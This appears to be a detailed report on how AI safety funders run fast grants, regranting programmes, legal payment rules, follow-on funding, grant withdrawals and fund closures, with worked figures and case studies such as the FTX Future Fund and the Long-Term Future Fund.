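The speculators have far larger budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 speculators with $400,000 to $500,000 each, roughly $20 million in total, all from Jaan Tallinn. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, so the four researchers from the earlier example, who have six weeks of money left, would need a speculator to approve their grant within about two weeks.

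Applicants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants must complete its full application, even if they need only urgent help, because a grant also guarantees them a place in the next round. According to the fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. The speculators who award these grants therefore both help projects that can't wait and decide which applications the main evaluators must consider.

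### Who pays if the next round disagrees

A direct grantor at Lightcone Commons spends money before the evaluators have given their opinion. If the grantor pays a project $10,000 now, the first $10,000 awarded to the project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget.

| Next round awards | Returned to the grantor's budget | New money for the project | Project's total | Lost from the grantor's budget |
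|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

If the round awards nothing, the project keeps its $10,000 and the grantor has $10,000 less to give away. The money comes from the funder who supplied the budget, not from the grantor personally. Lightcone encourages funders to refill part of the budget when a project narrowly misses an award, but they don't have to.

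If the round awards enough, other funders share the cost. Say the grantor's budget came from a funder with $3 million in the next round, and another funder with $9 million also wants the project. Under Lightcone's rule for splitting bills, the larger funder pays $7,500 of the $10,000 refill and the original funder pays $2,500. The project also gets its money months earlier.

The rule rewards caution, because a refill never exceeds the original grant. A grantor who spends the whole budget *B* each round and gets a fraction *p* back can give away *B*/(1 − *p*) in total. With $100,000, that is $333,000 if 70% comes back and $1 million if 90% does. A grantor who wants to keep giving therefore has a reason to choose projects the evaluators will like, although an independent budget is most useful for projects they might overlook. Funders can correct for this by increasing the budgets of grantors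 whose unusual choices turn out well.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, the next round's evaluators estimate how valuable each speculation grant was, Tallinn decides how much to spend on refilling speculators' budgets, and the fund divides that amount in proportion to the estimates. Suppose two speculators each gave one $50,000 grant, the evaluators judge one grant four times as valuable as the other, and Tallinn sets aside $100,000. The fund adds $80,000 to the budget of the speculator who made the more valuable grant and $20,000 to the other's, so the first budget ends up $30,000 larger than before the grants and the second $30,000 smaller.

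A speculator can therefore profit from finding something unusually good. But the evaluators give their verdict within months, before most research has produced results. Both rules mainly reward people for predicting what the next group of evaluators will think.

### When one grantor funds what the others refused

A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of the programme pointed out that rewarding big successes may let a speculator gain by backing a project that will probably do harm, if the evaluators can't give a harmful grant a negative value.

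Suppose 40 speculators each make one $50,000 grant and Tallinn sets aside $2 million for refills. If all the grants are judged equally valuable, each speculator gets a $50,000 refill. Now suppose one speculator instead backs a project with a 10% chance of being judged twenty times as valuable as each of the other grants and a 90% chance of being judged harmful. That speculator gets about $678,000 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The expected refill is about $68,000, which is more than for an ordinary grant and doesn't depend on how much harm the project does if it fails.

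Speculators are trusted and probably care about more than the size of their budgets, but even well-meaning ones make mistakes. When any one of them can approve a grant alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a project is funded, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Requiring a second grantor to agree would reduce it. The table's figures are based on an assumed 1% chance that a grantor backs a harmful project and a 10% chance that they back a good but unusual one, with each grantor deciding independently.

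| Grantors who read it | Approvals needed | Harmful project gets funded | Good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 33% | 99% |
| 40 | 2 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 26% |

If 40 people read an application, requiring a second approval prevents most harmful grants and blocks few good ones. If only ten read it, the requirement also blocks more than half of the good projects that would otherwise get money. Few applications are likely to get 40 readers, so a fund should require a second approval only for projects that could do serious harm, such as research on dangerous model capabilities, and not for grants that cover a researcher's travel or living costs.

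A fast grant is also hard to undo. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for a main-round grant to John Wentworth over public statements it objected to, but had already paid out an earlier speculation grant.

### Friends, conflicts and outsiders

Grantors can decide quickly because they know the people they fund, but this also makes favouritism likely. Two of the four regrantors who gave to Lightcone Infrastructure in Manifund's 2025 programme noted their connections to it. According to Manifund, many of that year's regrantors had received Manifund grants. Its wish list for 2026, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, includes five founders it funded early. Former grantees know what a new group needs, but if they choose the next grantees from their friends, they may never consider capable people they don't know.

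Refusing every application that involves a conflict of interest is also unfair, because applicants can lose funding over whom they know. Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas in 2025 because of complicated conflicts. A programme with several grantors can pass such an application to a grantor who has no connection to the applicant.

Publishing the reasons for each grant, as Manifund does, lets outsiders look for patterns. BlueDot's public list is less complete. When Manifund checked, the list included 851 of the 1,181 rapid grants and $2.09 million of the $3.50 million, omitting about 40% of the money. Some recipients may have asked for privacy, but a small fund could still publish how many of its grants went to people its staff already knew. It could also set aside part of its budget for people they didn't know.

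### Paying individuals, companies and foreign groups

A funder can pay an established charity under an ordinary grant agreement. Paying a researcher working alone, a start-up or a group abroad takes more legal work, and under American law how much more depends on whether the funder is a private foundation or a public charity. The table gives the general rules, which a new funder should check with a lawyer before making its first grant.

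| Recipient | Payer is a private foundation | Payer is a public charity |
|---|---|---|
| US public charity, or a project it sponsors | Ordinary grant | Ordinary grant |
| Individual | Needs advance IRS approval of its selection procedure | Must record the charitable purpose and how it chose |
| Company | Expenditure responsibility | Must make sure the money serves a charitable purpose |
| Foreign group without US charity status | Expenditure responsibility, or a finding that the group is equivalent to a US public charity | Must keep control and records of how the group spends the money |

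Expenditure responsibility requires a foundation to monitor how a recipient spends its grant. The foundation first checks the recipient's managers and track record. The recipient then signs an agreement to spend the grant only on the stated purpose, repay anything it spends otherwise, make its books available to the foundation, and avoid lobbying and election campaigns. A company must also hold the money in a separate charitable fund. The recipient reports on its spending and progress every year and at the end of the grant, and the foundation reports the grant to the IRS. If the recipient misuses the money, the foundation must try to recover it and withhold further payments. A foundation that skips these steps owes a tax of 20% of the grant. If the steps take 20 hours at $100 an hour, they cost $2,000, which is 10% of a $20,000 grant.

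The IRS approval for grants to individuals covers awards for study, travel and similar purposes, which can include research. The IRS approves the foundation's procedure once, so approval delays only the first grant. The procedure must be objective and non-discriminatory, a standard that a single grantor who chooses acquaintances on instinct would have trouble meeting. The foundation must also normally collect reports at least once a year.

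American donor-advised funds can't make grants to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays most speculation grants through such a fund, which probably explains why independent researchers must have a fiscal sponsor before they apply. It pays companies through Survival and Flourishing Corp, normally only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. By default, recipients must also release their work under open licences.

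Finding a fiscal sponsor can take longer than getting a grant decision, so a fund for urgent grants should provide one. Lightcone Commons sponsors individuals whose work qualifies as charitable and uses a separate company to pay recipients that aren't charities. In 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure used Hack Club Bank as the sponsor for Lightspeed Grants, which offered urgent applicants an answer within 14 days and paid them from speculators' budgets. Manifund also handles payments for others. According to its article *Why self fund your regranting*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten struggled to send money himself and gave Manifund the job for future rounds.

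If a private foundation gives money to a charity but earmarks it for a particular person and keeps control of the choice, the money legally counts as the foundation's own grant to that person, and the rules for such grants still apply. The foundation avoids those rules only if the charity is free to choose someone else.

Some people are still ineligible. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India. Mercor's safety fund pays only institutions in the United States and Britain, so an independent researcher can't receive its money directly.

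Grantees also have to plan for tax. BlueDot calls its career grants fellowships, not salaries, and leaves grantees to find out what they owe. Someone who needs $4,000 a month after tax for six months, and pays 25% in tax, needs a grant of $32,000 instead of $24,000. The application form should ask how much income applicants need before tax to cover their living costs, or those who have never had a grant may ask for too little.

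### What early grants led to

Manifund has published more about the results of its small grants than most funders have. Its best example is Timaeus, a research group that four regrantors funded with $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats this like an investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the $143,000 is worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had regranted in total.

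The conclusion depends heavily on giving Timaeus 20% of the credit. At 5%, the $143,000 would be worth $1.9 million, and its value would cover the whole programme only if Timaeus deserved at least 14%. Resolution's grant also includes $52 million that it may never receive. Without that money, even a 20% share gives slightly less than $5.2 million. Other donors gave three-quarters of what Timaeus raised in 2023, so it might have survived without Manifund. A later grant shows that a funder believed in the team, but not that its research made AI safer.

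Some of the smaller examples are more persuasive because the recipients had so little other money:

- Rob Long received $7,200 for five weeks of work on AI consciousness when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.
- ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, had a budget of $35,000 a year when regrantors gave it $38,000, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff.
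- Neuronpedia got its first $2,500 for a game and later became a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use.

Manifund chose these cases for a fundraising post. It had an AI system rank its past grants and used six of the top eight. The listed grants total about $741,000, one-seventh of what Manifund had regranted, and the post gives no failure rate for the rest. BlueDot reports that the 50 participants in its incubator weeks have raised over $10 million from outside funders, but it has no comparison group either, and a few large grants could account for most of that sum.

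A better test would follow every project for three years, along with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Spending an hour checking each of the 201 projects in Manifund's programme would cost about $20,000, or 0.4% of the money it gave them.

Manifund also wants to give more money to regrantors who make exciting grants, but one year's results are a poor way to identify them. The average regrantor made 11 grants in the 2025 programme. If one grant in twenty becomes a great success, 57% of regrantors with 11 grants would have none, even if all were equally skilled. Manifund should judge regrantors partly on their written reasons for making grants, and wait several years before judging their results.

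### From a first grant to a larger funder

A small grant can help a group attract larger ones by giving it something to show and a public recommendation. Manifund thinks its regrantors' published reasons for funding Timaeus helped the group when it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* reports that Timaeus later received $500,000 from that fund. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave $8,000 towards a review of AI safety research. Manifund mentioned it in a post, and Coefficient paid for the rest. BlueDot introduces its seed grantees to Coefficient and Longview, so they don't have to attract a grantmaker's attention on their own.

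Coefficient's Project Tailwind starts at $200,000, where BlueDot's seed grants stop, but it is for founders starting new organisations. The four researchers already have a group and need $480,000 a year. That is too much for BlueDot or the Transformative AI Fund, which rarely gives more than $300,000, and is close to the largest grant on Manifund. The remaining funders that accept general applications are mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and the GTR AI Safety Fund. The field is therefore weakest at supporting small groups in their second and third years.

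Timing makes it harder for new groups to get follow-on funding. BlueDot's seed grants last six to 12 months, and a Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months. A group with a six-month grant would have to apply for its next one almost immediately, before it had any results. Regrantors sometimes fill the gap. In April 2026, one gave Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, $150,000 as bridge funding, but few regrantors have budgets that large.

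Seed funders should plan for second grants when they make the first. BlueDot's first 19 seed grants averaged about $79,000. If it made 100 grants of that size, and 20 of the projects deserved another $300,000 each, the first grants would cost $7.9 million and the second $6 million. BlueDot could reserve some of its own money for second grants or get a larger funder to agree in advance to consider its best grantees. Otherwise, as it funds more new groups, more good ones will run out of money just as they start to produce results.

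## Renewing, withdrawing and closing

A funder and a grantee should agree on the terms for renewal, notice and unspent money before the first payment. They should also agree on whether the grantee gets a final grant if the funder decides not to renew, and when the funder can reclaim money it has already paid. A pooled fund also needs to agree with its donors on what happens to their money if the managers leave.

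### When the decision comes too late

Suppose a group costs $100,000 a month to run and has $500,000 in the bank. It asks a funder to renew its grant, and the funder takes five months to decide. If the funder says yes and pays the same day, the group survives with nothing to spare. If the decision comes a month late, the group is $100,000 short and can't pay its staff.

In fact, the group has to act much sooner. Say it owes its staff two months' notice, and closing down would cost another $50,000 for rent, unused holiday and final accounts. It must give notice while it still has $250,000. It reaches that point two and a half months after applying, two and a half months before the decision.

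To wait safely for an answer, a group needs a runway of *d* + *n* + *w*/*c* months when it applies, where *d* is the number of months the funder takes to decide, *n* is the number of months' notice, *w* is the cost of closing and *c* is the monthly cost. For this group that is 5 + 2 + 0.5, or 7.5 months. The table shows the same calculation for the decision times that some funders state.

| Funder | Stated time | Runway needed when applying |
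|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks | About 4 months |
| Coefficient Giving's capacity-building calls | Up to 3 months | 5.5 months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6–8 months | 8.5–10.5 months |

These times can slip. The Transformative AI Fund warns on its form of longer waits than usual. Schmidt Sciences was due to decide on two of its 2026 calls in the summer but, according to Manifund, had announced no winners by 1 November.

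The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its main recommendations in September, as planned, but a group with exactly five months of money at the April deadline would have run out eight days before they came out. A speculation grant might not have helped much, because many in the 2025 round were between $10,000 and $40,000, and $40,000 would keep this group going for 12 days. The fund also has no renewals, so past grantees must submit a new application.

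A funder can remove most of the danger by deciding within two months. If it can't, it can promise at the start to pay the $250,000 closing cost if it refuses to renew, so that the group can keep everyone employed while it waits. If the funder refuses three renewals in ten, the promise costs it an average of $75,000 per group, about 6% of a year's funding.

### Final grants

There is little good evidence on how funders should withdraw. Nobody has separated the effect of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's two years of parting support from that of the rest of its programme. The NIH study of funding gaps is more useful on timing. Even short gaps did lasting damage, so a final grant has to arrive before salaries stop.

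A final grant also can't make up for the loss of a dominant funder. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons policy, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field and made final "capstone" grants. Four years later, Longview Philanthropy was helping to launch a $10 million consortium to "revitalize" nuclear philanthropy. If Coefficient Giving left AI safety, its grantees would have a similar problem, because a year's notice would help only if other funders could take over about half the field's budget.

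A funder can close most small grants more simply, with a final grant of two or three months' pay that would let the researcher finish a paper and look for a job. This grant should not require a new project, or the researcher will spend the time on that instead.

### Unspent money and repayment

A grantee that must return any money unspent by the end date has a reason to spend it quickly. A fund can avoid this by letting small grantees keep modest balances for any charitable work. When an American charity closes, its remaining assets must go to a charitable purpose anyway. A group under a fiscal sponsor should check its sponsorship contract, since the sponsor usually owns the money and may have to approve a transfer if the group leaves.

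Having to repay money already spent is far more dangerous. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, turned down $1.5 million from the US National Science Foundation. It objected mainly to a condition restricting diversity programmes across all its work, not only the security work the grant would fund. Breaking the condition would also have let the government reclaim money the foundation had already spent, which *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal to US government* (2025) calls an "enormous, open-ended financial risk". In a separate post on Python's forum, the foundation said that reviewers had already recommended the proposal for funding.

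Few small groups could repay a year's salaries, so a grant agreement should limit repayment to money the grantee hasn't spent or has spent on something the agreement forbids.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

No wording in a grant agreement would have protected grantees of the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, financed the fund, which opened in February 2022. By September it had committed roughly $160 million, much of it to AI safety and other work on catastrophic risks. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

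Grantees still waiting for money had at best a creditor's claim, and only if they held a binding promise from an organisation in the bankruptcy. Those who had already been paid risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law generally lets a bankrupt company's estate recover what the company gave away in the two years before it filed, if the company was already insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A grant brings the funder no such value, so a charity could face a claim even if it had acted honestly and spent every dollar.

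Effective Ventures, which then housed EA Funds, agreed to pay FTX's estate about $27 million, roughly everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. This is the largest known settlement by a charity in this field. A grantee can't remove the risk of such a claim through its grant agreement, because the claim belongs to the funder's creditors and not to the funder.

Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, argues that Coefficient should have paid for investigations of Bankman-Fried and its own main donors. He would also like journalists to investigate Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, where he is an evaluator. An investigation might well have missed a fraud that FTX's professional investors missed. But a fund that takes a large share of its money from one volatile fortune should at least find out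 where that fortune comes from and keep some reserves from other donors.

The Future Fund also gave budgets to regrantors whose names it kept private. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied to Young that he respected the aim of avoiding distorted relationships in the community but thought the secrecy hadn't really worked. Young had heard that people put on a performance for regrantors anyway, which is hearsay but fits the case for publishing who chose each grant.

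### Withdrawing a promised grant

A funder may also change its mind about a grantee. On 30 September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced a recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Three days later it withdrew the recommendation, saying it had learned of public statements by him that were "contrary to the values of SFF". The passage that Manifund quotes doesn't identify the statements. Wentworth kept the speculation grant he had already received, but the funders said they would not pay the rest.

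The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably owed him nothing more, because it only recommends grants and the funder pays them separately. On its 2025 results page, the fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants, but the only reason it gave was that a grant might be difficult or slow to arrange. Grantees could reasonably have concluded that the decision on merit was final. However, according to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company that runs the rounds can also object to a proposed grant and decline to facilitate it, most likely when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

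American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on, for example by turning down a job. A grantee would find it hard to argue reasonable reliance after three days and a published warning, but easier after three months. A funder that delays payment therefore takes on some legal risk as well as inconveniencing the grantee.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, withdrew at an earlier stage, after sending a letter of intent to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, a Swedish media foundation. The institute said later checks showed that the foundation did not share its values or charitable purposes, and in November 2022 it told the foundation there would be no grant. A letter of intent is not usually binding, but recipients may treat it as a promise and outsiders may treat it as an endorsement. The institute could have avoided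 the problem by finishing its checks before sending the letter.

The Sigrid Rausing Trust, a British human rights funder, had the clearest legal position because it had put its rules in the grant agreement. Its grantees may not glorify violence or use inflammatory or discriminatory language, and the trust may suspend or cancel a grant if they do. According to its *Statement*, the trust reviewed all its grantees' public statements after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the bombardment of Gaza, and cancelled some grants. It also withdrew invitations to reapply from three organisations, one of which had affirmed the right of oppressed peoples "to self-determine their resistance".

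| Funder | What the grantee had | What the funder probably owed |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Promises, some partly paid | A creditor's claim at most |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | An announced recommendation | Nothing beyond the earlier grant |
| Future of Life Institute | A letter of intent | Nothing |
| Sigrid Rausing Trust | A signed agreement with a conduct clause | Nothing, if the grantee broke the clause |

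A conduct clause gives grantees warning, but whether a statement is "inflammatory" is still a matter of opinion. Researchers who criticise AI companies or call for strict laws could reasonably fear that the word would be applied to them. A narrower clause could cover threats, harassment and support for violence, and specify whether it applies to old statements and to personal accounts.

A fund that wants to withdraw should tell the grantee the reason privately, allow a week or two for a reply, and then pay for a short notice period unless the grantee's conduct was extreme. In a field with few funders, a researcher whose grant is publicly withdrawn may lose other grants too. Chen has suggested an "AI safety court" that would hear disputes in the community and publish its reasoning, or a mediation service. No such body exists, but a fund could name an outside arbitrator in its grant agreements.

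### How the Long-Term Future Fund closed

When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, three times what it gave in all of 2025, so it did not close for lack of money.

The main account of the Long-Term Future Fund's closure is *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). It is evidently by the fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, who stresses that the other managers may disagree with parts of it. He writes that the field had few other funders when the fund started in 2017 and now has several that make many grants. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka had just started.

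Parikh also doubts that evaluators' time is the main limit on spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field more often fails to notice important ideas that are unpopular or overlooked. He also thinks full-time grantmakers are badly placed to notice them because they spend too little time running organisations or doing research, which is why the fund relied on part-time managers.

EA Funds drew the opposite conclusion and gave the successor a full-time head. It credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to the same change. The old fund's record supports EA Funds on this point, since it made 20 grants in a year and ended with $3.7 million unspent, probably because it was short of staff time. Parikh accepts that small grants benefit from dedicated staff. His argument is stronger for choosing which unusual ideas to back, and a full-time manager could ask part-time researchers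 for help with that.

His last reason was legal and institutional friction. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Most of its grants caused no difficulty, but many of those that excited Parikh most went to individuals, companies or work close to policy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and carried legal or reputational risk for the charity, and he found himself considering only grants it could comfortably handle. He calls the charity's choice reasonable, but he didn't want to keep working under it.

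The Transformative AI Fund has the same host and still accepts such applications. Parikh understands that the charity is improving its procedures. Donors can check this by looking at how many of the new fund's grants go to individuals and companies, and how long those grants take.

The managers allocated about $2.8 million of the balance to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, meaning work aimed at the far future. Around $2 million of this went through Lightcone's first round. The remaining $0.9 million was a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, so it could start making grants before raising its own money.

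The managers reasoned that donors had trusted them personally, so they should allocate most of what was left. The seed grant fits that reasoning less well, because a new team will spend it. The new fund also has a narrower scope than the old one, which could support any work on the long-term future. It will pay for biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI. However, most of the old fund's recent grants had concerned AI.

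Sending money through Habryka's new platform created a conflict of interest, since he had founded it and also managed the old fund. A reader of the announcement welcomed Lightcone's decision to waive its fee, worth about $100,000. But the waiver does not address the larger risk the reader pointed out, which was bias in who gets the grants, because many applicants would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing.

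The managers retired the name because they thought the fund's reputation reflected the judgement of particular people. A new team with the old name would have received credit or blame for decisions it hadn't made. Retiring the name meant that EA Funds gave up a chance to raise money on a record of more than 820 grants.

Applicants fared fairly well. The fund passed applications to Lightcone if the applicants had agreed to share them, and told those applicants they didn't need to reapply. The managers kept considering live applications for the remaining money and promised everyone an answer. With permission, they could also send promising applications to the new fund. Applicants who had refused to share lost those extra chances, so a closing fund should ask again for permission.

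Some applicants may still lose out. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an earlier fundraising essay by the fund, put the minimum useful budget for its kind of work at well over $1 million a year. It also said that anyone was unlikely to replace the fund fully soon, because proposed alternatives often failed quickly or did less than planned. The seed grant is below that minimum, so the new fund depends on raising more.

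### The closures that followed

Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which it opened in August 2022 so that anyone could support work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690, and made six grants. Longview explains in its closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, that running a public fund well takes sustained attention and that its own strength is advising major donors. The decision makes sense for an organisation that expects to move $200 million this year, but it leaves small donors with one fewer option.

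The closure of Longview's fund was tidier than the Long-Term Future Fund's, partly because there were no open applications. Longview set 30 September 2026 as the last day for gifts, planned one more grant round and promised a final report. It pointed donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund.

Since 2023, Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund had relied on two recommended funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's, and both were closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that gifts received before October would still go to those two for their final rounds. Part of the money received later may go to Longview's separate nuclear fund if that fund passes an evaluation due by December. The rest will wait for more evaluations in early 2027, so a gift made in October may take about six months to reach a project.

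Giving What We Can wanted to evaluate several funds in 2026, but only one of the eight it approached was ready. If no fund passes evaluation in 2027, Giving What We Can's own researchers will choose grants with expert advice. Holding the money is defensible, but a donor who thinks the next year is critical for AI safety should probably give elsewhere.

The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum took over when its first administrator shut down, seems to be ending without a formal closure. As of November 2026, it had announced no grants that year, and Manifund judges that it is winding down. A plain notice that the fund is closed would serve applicants better, even if a little money remains.

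### What donors should agree to in advance

Donors may have chosen a fund for its managers, its subject or the charity that runs it. If the managers leave the charity or the fund changes its subject, someone has to decide whether unspent donations should move with the managers, go to work on the original subject or stay with the charity. A fund can ask donors for their preference on the donation form, or state one rule for everyone.

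Refunds are rarely practical. The fund may have promised the money to grantees, and an American donor who has claimed a tax deduction generally can't just take the gift back. Large donors can instead negotiate a right to redirect their unspent share to another charity within, say, 60 days of a change of managers or host. Before transferring that share, the fund should set aside enough to pay every grant it has promised.

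When a fund has thousands of small donors, most won't answer an email asking what to do with $690, so what happens to the money depends mostly on the default. A sensible default would be to pay existing commitments first, then consider open applications, and send the remainder to a named fund with a similar purpose. The managers should check every year that the named fund still exists and doesn't depend on theirs.
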